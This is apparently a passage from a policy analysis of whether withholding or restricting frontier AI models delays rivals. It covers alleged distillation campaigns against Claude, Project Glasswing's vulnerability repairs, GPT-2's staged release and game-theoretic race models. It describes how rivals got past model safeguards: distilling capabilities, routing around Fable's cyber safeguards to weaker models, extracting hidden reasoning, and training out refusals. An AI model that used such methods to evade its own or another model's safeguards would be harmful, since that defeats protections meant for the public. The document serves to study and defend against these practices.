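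Both experiments used a mathematics competition, where answers are easy to check, and gave the student the teacher's full reasoning. A rival may gain less if it sees only part of the reasoning, or if it wants help with tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### What American developers allege

Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and nobody objects to that. The dispute is about companies that secretly train on a competitor's model against its terms of use. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this with Claude. It made further accusations in September. The table gives the minimum number of exchanges (a request and Claude's response) that Anthropic alleges for each company.

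| Company | Claimed in February | Claimed in September | Main abilities targeted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July | Software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | Reasoning, coding, use of tools |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | Coding, use of tools |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Reasoning, grading answers |
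| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | Reasoning, cyberattacks |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | Coding |

The September figures total about 190 million, but they probably include much of an earlier allegation against Alibaba. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba. Adding the two Alibaba figures would probably count many of those exchanges twice.

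These volumes are weak evidence of how much the companies gained. If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples could give a model most of R1's capability, 151 million exchanges are more than enough to matter. But many exchanges were never used to train a student model. According to Anthropic, Z.ai used most of its exchanges during one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected, and Moonshot used Claude to answer some of its own customers' questions. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems. This kind of help would speed up a rival's research even if the rival never trained a model on Claude's outputs.

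Anthropic has not published a figure for the gains. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that the company cannot quantify them precisely, but its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called them "substantial".

OpenAI and Google made similar complaints in February. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter in which OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. OpenAI added that Chinese companies had moved from copying reasoning to more elaborate methods that combined generated data, large-scale data cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning.

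In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) went further. It claims that distillation is the "core" of six Chinese companies' development strategy and significantly shortens their development. However, some of its details can't be right as printed. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, more than six months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the error is a reason not to rely on the advisory for precise dates.

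### Replies and outside assessments

The accused companies have mostly said nothing. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that none of the three companies named in February had responded publicly when it was published. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese government has rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI.

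*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, includes a fuller reply from Tian Feng, a former dean of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He argued that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to protect its monopoly. He has a point about how common distillation is. Tom's Hardware mentions a report that the American company Thinking Machines generated some of its early training data with other developers' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But his reply doesn't address Anthropic's complaint, which was about secrecy and breach of its terms. Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well.

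SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 assessment by an American think tank, took the allegations seriously but noted that nobody had independently verified the counts. It also acknowledged that benchmark results cannot separate a company's own progress from its gains from distillation. Just Security, a law and policy site, cites the Brookings Institution's similarly cautious view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers get close to the leaders with far less computing power.

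The most specific dispute is about Kimi K3. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a White House official, claimed to have information that Moonshot had used Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to help develop K3. Moonshot had not responded publicly when *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reported the claim. Some experts doubted that Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models came out so close together. Anthropic published Fable 5's safety documentation only 37 days before Moonshot unveiled K3, and export controls interrupted access to Fable until the end of June. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and to K3's own technical innovations.

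The claim and the doubts could both be correct. Moonshot could hardly have trained a model of K3's size from scratch in five weeks, but it could have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training. If so, Fable improved K3, but most of K3's capability came from elsewhere.

K3 also sometimes identifies itself as Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, found this in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude. It doesn't show whether Moonshot collected that text deliberately or picked it up from the internet, and it gives almost no indication of how much ability K3 gained from it.

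### What distillation does not explain

DeepSeek's own research accounts for part of its success. Before R1, it trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a base model without first giving it worked examples. The model's score on AIME 2024, a math competition, rose from 16% to 71%. DeepSeek published the method, so other developers could use it without copying anyone's answers. They would also need a strong base model, a lot of computing power and engineers who can train at that scale, none of which they can get from a competitor's answers.

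However, a rival's reinforcement learning can also depend on the leader's models. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the grades could serve as the reward in training. DeepSeek has also acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models, although it denied adding them on purpose. Some of a model's capability may therefore come from a leader's models even if its developer never set out to distil them.

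The size of the gap over time doesn't show how much of a rival's capability comes from the leader's models either. On SCSP's approximate reading of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best Chinese model was about 3 points behind the best American one in January 2025 and about 9 points behind in November. The US agencies allege large-scale distillation during that year, so distillation wasn't enough to keep the gap small. It might have kept the gap from growing more, but only a comparison with a world without distillation could show that.

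To measure how much of a rival's capability comes from Claude, someone would have to train the rival's base model twice, once with Claude's answers and once without, and compare the results. The companies best placed to do this have little reason to publish what they find. The closest existing comparison is DeepSeek's experiment with two Qwen models.

Distillation also explains very little of how the leading American developers keep up with each other. GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview on one simulated cyberattack 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which the public could not access. OpenAI must have developed most of that ability independently.

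### When a release brings the rival forward

Suppose developer A finishes a dangerous model. A rival with weak safeguards needs nine months to match it alone, but only four if A releases the model and the rival can train on its outputs. Withholding the model therefore delays a poorly guarded equivalent by five months, even if A would have released its own model with good safeguards.

Rivals could learn from A's earlier models because A had released them. If they matched the last few in about four months, A might overlook this and assume that they will match the next one just as quickly even if A withholds it. The lags that researchers have measured for open-weight models mostly come from similar cases, so they may underestimate how long rivals would take to match a model that nobody outside the company can use. If A releases its model because it expects a rival to match it in four months,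 the release itself may be what allows the rival to do so that quickly.

Followers can react quickly to a release. Anthropic claims that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In this example, A gains at most five months by withholding its model, and it may gain less because the rival may find another model to learn from. Suppose another leading developer releases an equally good model *s* months after A finishes its own, and the rival can match that one in four months as well. The rival then catches up after nine months or *s* + 4 months, whichever comes first, so withholding gains A five months or *s* months, whichever is smaller. If the other developer releases its model after one month, A gains one month. If it takes 16 days, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, A gains about half a month.

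According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to distil Fable's skill at cyberattacks before releasing GLM-5.3, but Fable's safeguards made this harder and Z.ai eventually gave up. It then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker. This supports the sceptic to some extent, since one company's protections led the rival to use a competitor's model. But Z.ai also had to use an older Claude model, mainly to grade the other model's answers. Anthropic doesn't report how much worse GLM-5.3 was as a result, so it is unclear how much the protections achieved.

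The figure of nine months may also be too high if A's previous models remain available, because the rival can keep learning from those. And if distillation saves the rival only one month, preventing it by withholding the model can delay the rival by at most one month. A developer that cites distillation as a reason to withhold a model therefore needs to estimate how much time distillation saves its rivals, and it can't get that estimate from the number of exchanges they have collected.

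### Whether safeguards survive

Anthropic claims that its safeguards do not transfer to a distilled model. This must be true of safeguards that operate outside the model, such as monitoring, bans on abusive accounts and classifiers that screen requests. A rival that trains on Claude's answers gets none of these.

Refusals are different, because a student model can learn to refuse from examples of a teacher refusing. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models produced less toxic text than the models they started from, apparently because they picked up some of ChatGPT's caution along with its style. But the rival chooses which answers to train on and can easily leave the refusals out, so whether refusals survive depends mostly on what the rival wants.

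A student model can also acquire a dangerous ability from harmless answers. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from a student model's training digits. After they adjusted how readily it guessed 3, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher model gave to 3 when shown other digits. Text contains much less of this information than these probabilities do, so the result may not carry over fully to chatbots.

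Some evidence suggests that distillation can also transfer dangerous capabilities. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* reports that training open-weight models on a well-guarded model's answers to harmless chemistry questions closed about 40% of the gap between them and an unrestricted frontier model on dangerous chemistry tasks. Anthropic reports that its own research also suggests distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities, even when the answers it learns from contain little about those subjects.

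If these results hold more widely, they weaken the case for releasing a model with a narrow filter. A filter on weapons questions may stop an amateur who uses the model directly, but it won't stop a rival from using it to improve its own model's reasoning and later offering the improved model to the same amateur. In the example with A, the filter protects the public for four months, while withholding the model does so for up to nine.

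### Making distillation harder

Developers can hide a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1-preview in September 2024, when it showed users only a summary. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning too, and expects this to make copied answers less useful for training. A rival can still train its own model on the final answers and an outline of the method, but not on every step. It can also still ask the leader's model to grade its own model's work. Anthropic admits that some attempts to extract the hidden reasoning succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 followed o1-preview by only four months, although this may show only that DeepSeek could develop much of the ability itself. Hiding the reasoning also prevents honest customers from checking how the model reached its answer.

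Companies can also subtly alter responses when they suspect distillation, as the NSA, CISA and FBI advise, so that the student model learns less. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) tested a related idea, in which the teacher model words its reasoning so that it makes poor training material. Students learned less from it, but the teacher's own accuracy fell further as the effect grew stronger.

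Altering answers only for suspicious accounts avoids that problem for most users, but the developer has to identify the right accounts. Suppose 1,000 of a company's million accounts belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest accounts. It would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, who would get worse answers without knowing why. To do this responsibly, a developer would need a far more accurate detector or a second check. Distillers may also notice the altered answers, since the agencies report that distillers already test the quality of the answers they receive.

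The US government has done less than its statements suggest. In April 2026 the White House promised to share information and explore ways of holding foreign companies accountable, which Uren found underwhelming. In June the government planned to put DeepSeek on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid a confrontation with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July. By mid-October the government had still not listed any company for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the federal government to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

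Vetted access, in which a developer offers a model only to customers it has approved, appears to work better. Anthropic attributes almost 200 million exchanges with its public models to rivals, but it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, neither of which is public. Anthropic might have missed some attempts, and an approved customer could leak or sell the model's answers. But a rival needs many answers to distil a model, and unusual use is easier to notice among a few known customers than among millions of strangers.

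A developer can also undo this protection itself by training its next public model on the restricted model's answers, as developers often do to make cheaper versions. The public model then gains some of the restricted ability, and rivals can train their own models on its answers. Vetted access also becomes less effective as the developer approves more people. Uren thinks the export controls on Fable and Mythos would probably have prevented distillation, but only because they kept almost everyone from using the models.

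## What can be done with the time a restriction buys?

A head start of a few months prevents some harm while it lasts, and defenders may use it to fix weaknesses before attackers have a model as good. Meanwhile, customers go without the model, and its developer may lose ground to rivals. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the best-documented attempt to use such a head start, and far more weaknesses were found than fixed.

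### The value of a delay

A simple account adds up these effects:

net value = months of lead × (monthly harm prevented − monthly benefit lost) + lasting gain from repairs − lasting competitive loss

The benefit lost is what legitimate users would have gained from the model. The gain from repairs is the harm that work done during the lead prevents after the lead ends. The competitive loss is any position relative to rivals that the developer never regains.

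Suppose a restriction prevents 10 arbitrary units of harm a month and deprives users of 6 units of benefit a month. Each month of repairs is worth 5 units, and the competitive loss is 15 units in total. With a four-month lead, the restriction has a net value of 4 × (10 − 6 + 5) − 15 = 21 units. With a one-month lead, its net value is −6. The net value is zero when the lead is about 1.7 months.

| Months of lead | Repairs from the start | Repairs from the second month | No repairs |
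| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −6 | −11 | −11 |
| 2 | +3 | −2 | −7 |
| 4 | +21 | +16 | +1 |
| 6 | +39 | +34 | +9 |

If defenders don't fix flaws in the time gained, even four months barely outweigh the drawbacks of the restriction. The middle column is probably more realistic than the one to its left, because defenders need time to find a flaw, confirm it and write a fix.

The result also depends on which rival ends the lead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on one simulated attack after 16 days, and a lead of that length would give about −10 with repairs from the start. Kimi K3, whose safeguards didn't stop attacks, took 100 days to match it, which would give about +15.

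The account treats the restriction as useless once a rival catches up, although some misusers won't switch to the rival's model. It also uses a single figure for the competitive loss, which may well grow with each month of delay. And it should count a repair only if nobody would have made it in time anyway.

Nobody can yet measure most of these terms. A developer can only forecast how long its lead will last until a rival releases a comparable model. Nobody can count the attacks a restriction prevented, because they never happened, or separate the competitive loss from everything else that affects a company's sales. A developer can estimate the revenue it gives up, but not what its customers would have done with the model. A count of repairs can mislead, because fixing one flaw in a widely used encryption library may matter more than fixing hundreds of others.

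### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from the public. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, wrote that day that the company's reason was to give the software industry time to prepare, because the model was so good at security research. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven other launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

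The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, some of them very old. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to a progress report also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large amount of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

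Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. That is a good record for an automated tool, but someone still had to check each reported flaw.

### From discovery to repair

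The progress report gives the first counts of open-source flaws at each stage. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the totals for reports and patches the next day in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them. A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that a model has produced and nobody has checked.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
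| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The November figures cover all Claude models, so not every repair can be attributed to Mythos Preview. Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month, while Anthropic's total of reported flaws rose by about 640 a month. Anthropic sent many of the later reports without an independent check, so some will turn out to be false alarms.

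How many flaws people fixed before comparable models became widely available depends on which models count as comparable. GPT-5.5 came out before Anthropic had published any count. The last count before Anthropic's own general release in June was 97. If maintainers worked at an even pace between the two counts, they had patched about 310 flaws by 27 July, the date by which Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights. These figures exclude fixes to the partners' own software, for which Anthropic has given examples, such as Firefox, but no total.

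Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number in May. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, some had fixed flaws without announcing the fixes, and the reports were adding to an already overloaded system. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The first reason is weaker now, since anything reported in May passed the 90-day mark in August.

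Anthropic was also a bottleneck. By 8 October it had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had manually reviewed only about 6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It then launched a scanner that maintainers can run on request, but they have to check the results themselves. That gets reports out faster but gives maintainers more work. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had nine left to assess.

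The security company VulnCheck, the project's most persistent auditor, counts 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). That is only 15 more than in September, which VulnCheck calls a "staggering failure". Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 fixes for the same date, so 217 is probably too low, but even 629 is under 2% of the candidates.

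Two of VulnCheck's other arguments are weaker. It takes a sharp rise in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck also concludes that the danger isn't accumulating, because attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. That low number could mean that attackers had little use for the flaws or that the fixes reached users in time.

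VulnCheck made a better point in June, when it warned that attackers might find some of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Even a fix can briefly put users at risk, because attackers can study it to work out what was wrong, as GLM-5.3 later did with Firefox.

### Who can use the time

Repairs went much faster where the people who found the flaws also owned the code. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. Open-source maintainers patched 97 in about six weeks with the help of a stronger model. The types of flaws may have differed, but having staff and control over the code seems to have mattered at least as much as the model.

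A lead does little for defenders who can't get the model or can't act on what it finds. In the example, suppose half the defenders have access and only half of those can fix what they find before the lead ends. Repairs are then worth 1.25 a month instead of 5, and a four-month lead is worth +6 instead of +21.

Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best tools, while Anthropic was then serving about 200 organisations. Software updates partly offset this shortfall, because when Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. But a hospital that runs old equipment may be unable to install it.

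Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, raised this problem in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*. She approved of Glasswing's expansion but said that critical infrastructure is very hard to patch and that it was unclear how much organisations with few resources would benefit. She also asked whether AI companies should choose who gets early access. A company may favour its large customers, and an outsider can't easily tell whether it has left out a more vulnerable organisation.

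### The general release

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company blocked Fable 5 from responding in high-risk areas of cybersecurity and biology and had the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer most of those requests. A version with fewer restrictions, Mythos 5, went only to vetted partners.

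The delay gave both defenders and the developer more time. In April, Anthropic had planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before releasing any model like Mythos Preview. Better safeguards are also a lasting gain, so the simple account should include them along with the repairs.

It is hard to tell whether nine weeks were enough. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later it released Fable 5. The safeguards were probably almost finished on 2 June, since testers had spent thousands of hours attacking them in the weeks before launch. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to hurry, because it had confidentially filed paperwork for a stock-market listing just over a week before the release.

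On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it objected that the capability in question was "widely available from other models", including GPT-5.5. People often use the same argument against restrictions like Anthropic's own, but Anthropic applied it only to a few simple flaws that it said other public models could already find, not to everything Mythos 5 could do. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic restored global access to Fable about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls.

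Anthropic limited its less restricted models to vetted users and gradually admitted more people. In October it began offering security professionals three levels of access, with fewer blocked requests for those who qualified. A developer can thus release most of a model's abilities and still use its lead over rivals in one that it restricts.

### Could cheaper models find the same flaws?

If attackers could already do everything Mythos Preview did with a cheap open model, the restriction gained no time. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, made the best-known case for this. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he extracted the relevant code for two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small or cheap models, most of them with open weights.

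All eight models found the flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The smallest cost $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The old flaw in OpenBSD was much harder. One model explained it completely and another partly, while a third labeled the code safe.

After a reader's challenge, Fort also tested six models on the corrected FreeBSD code, three times each. Five wrongly reported a flaw at least once. Such models could find real bugs but would also swamp maintainers with false alarms, so Fort argues that the system around the model matters more than the model.

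*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a former penetration tester, replies that Fort's models had too much help. They saw only the relevant code, and for the OpenBSD flaw the prompt named the feature that caused it. The essay cites a test by Semgrep, which makes code scanners, in which models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had to search the whole file. None found either flaw. Even when the testers pointed to the right function, the models mostly failed.

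AISLE later built a system that narrowed the search automatically and rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw using cheap models. AISLE did not claim that the system had also rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw. In another post, AISLE claims that, on the public evidence, it matches Mythos at finding and fixing flaws, but not at turning them into attacks.

The difference is larger for attacks. According to the essay, Mythos Preview achieved the most serious outcome on 16 to 18 of the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench, and GPT-5.5 did so on one or two. Fort asked his models only to reason about how an attack might work, not to build a working one, and he accepts that Mythos may be ahead at building them.

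The security writer Bruce Schneier was more dismissive. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic asks people to trust figures they can't check. The essay notes that he had relied on research by AISLE, a company he apparently advises. But his complaint about the figures was reasonable. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, he had asked how many false alarms the model produces before anyone filters its output. Outside firms have since confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but they looked mostly at the ones that seemed most serious, so nobody outside Anthropic can yet answer his question.

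Mythos Preview's lead was probably small for finding simple flaws, larger for subtle ones and largest for writing attacks. That pattern somewhat helps a developer that wants to restrict a model because, as Fort points out, defenders mostly need to find, check and patch flaws, and rarely need a complete attack. A restriction on writing attacks therefore takes little from them, and they can start on many of the repairs with models that anyone can buy. But some defenders would therefore have found the same flaws without Mythos Preview, so Anthropic can't count every repair as a benefit of the restriction.

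### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, after designating GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, OpenAI restricted the model's advanced cyber abilities and released the rest. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. On 3 September, OpenAI began offering other customers a version that refused advanced cyber requests. It planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

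This is close to what Anthropic did with Fable 5, except that Anthropic had first withheld the whole model for nine weeks. Restricting only the dangerous part sacrifices much less than withholding everything. In the example, suppose it reduces the benefit lost from 6 to 1 a month and the competitive loss from 15 to 3. Even a one-month lead is then worth 9 + 5 − 3, or +11, compared with −6 for withholding everything. If the limits stop only half of the harm, the lead is still worth +6.

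The calculation assumes that defenders make as many repairs as they would if no one else had the model. Whether they do depends on how many of them get the full version. The calculation also leaves out distillation from the public version, which could end the lead sooner.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI had tried to buy time once before, with GPT-2, a model that now seems harmless. GPT-2 could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it released only a version with 124 million parameters instead of the full 1.5 billion. It released larger versions in May and August.

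On 22 August, about six months after the announcement, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently been master's students at Brown University, published their own version of the full model. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. They argued that their replication showed OpenAI's caution could achieve little, since others could do the same. OpenAI nevertheless kept to its schedule and released the full model on 5 November.

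*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the time. OpenAI and outside researchers studied how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it. One detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. The company had found no strong evidence of misuse by then. It continued the staged release after others had published larger models to give future developers a complete example to learn from.

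The six-month lead allowed some research but hardly any defence, because GPT-2's risks had no equivalent of a software patch. The replica also served as an accidental test, since for 75 days anyone could download a model of about the same ability, and no wave of misuse followed. The danger was probably small from the start, so even a long lead would probably have prevented little harm. Nobody could have been sure of that in February 2019, and GPT-2's case is weak evidence about models that can write working attacks.

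### Software and biology

The case for delay is strongest when defenders can make permanent repairs quickly. A software company can often fix a flaw in weeks and send the fix to millions of machines. Once a machine has the fix, an attacker with a better model can't use that flaw against it.

Biological defences take much longer. Nobody can immunise people against every virus that someone might make, and a vaccine against just one normally takes years to develop. The first authorised Covid-19 vaccines took almost a year from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, even with enormous funding and earlier research on related viruses. Defenders who don't know which virus to expect have to rely on general measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and improving ventilation. Governments could begin some of these within a few months but could hardly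 finish them in that time.

A short lead in biology therefore mostly postpones the danger. In the example, the repairs are worth close to nothing, and a developer needs almost four months to break even. Repairs are also slow in parts of cybersecurity, such as old industrial equipment that is hard to update.

But postponing a biological catastrophe can be worth a lot, because the harm it would do is so much greater. In the earlier example with developers A and B, restricting both models lowered the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 4 in 1,000. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, each month the restrictions last saves about 330 lives on average, even if nobody repairs anything. But when the restrictions end, the yearly risk goes back to 5 in 1,000. A restriction on a cyber model can have a lasting benefit after a few months if defenders work quickly, whereas one on a biological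 model may have to stay in place for years. One developer can't keep the capability scarce for that long unless its rivals are slow or restrict their models too.

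## Does competition push danger thresholds down?

If one developer can't keep a capability scarce for long, whether restricting its model helps depends largely on whether its rivals also treat their models as dangerous. Competition may make them less willing to do so. A developer under pressure can loosen a capability threshold by raising it, demanding more proof that a model has crossed it, or requiring less of itself once a model has. Game theorists have shown how competition can reward this, though their results depend on how much each competitor minds losing. The evidence from real companies is limited and mixed.

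### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

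For example, suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If both choose a safety level of 0.9, the more capable team wins by 0.6 to 0.3, with a 10% chance of disaster. If the weaker team then cuts its safety level to 0.5, it wins by 0.7 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster rises to 50%.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

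Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. This is easiest to work out when no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

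s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when µ = 2.

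| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At µ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

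When every team knows all the capabilities, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.9 allows a safety level of 0.9 and a lead of 0.3 allows only 0.3, so the leader can take strong precautions only if it is well ahead. But knowing rivals' capabilities can also reduce the risk. With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's.

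With a lax danger threshold, as with a low safety level, the developer releases sooner and accepts more risk. But AI companies release several models a year and sell them side by side, rather than running a single race with one winner, and a model from any of them could cause harm. The percentages therefore show whether each factor raises or lowers the risk of disaster, not how large that risk is.

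### Luck and laggards

In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. With two states racing, state 1 wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose *k* is 0.5 higher than its rival's wins 73% of the time when *m* is 2 and 99% of the time when *m* is 10. In a more decisive race, a state gains more by reducing safety, and the risk is usually higher. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise, states that discover a large gap compete less, which lowers the risk by more than discovering a small gap raises it.

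In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, which is closer to the situation of AI companies. This makes the race more dangerous, because safety becomes partly a public good and each side has less reason to contribute to it.

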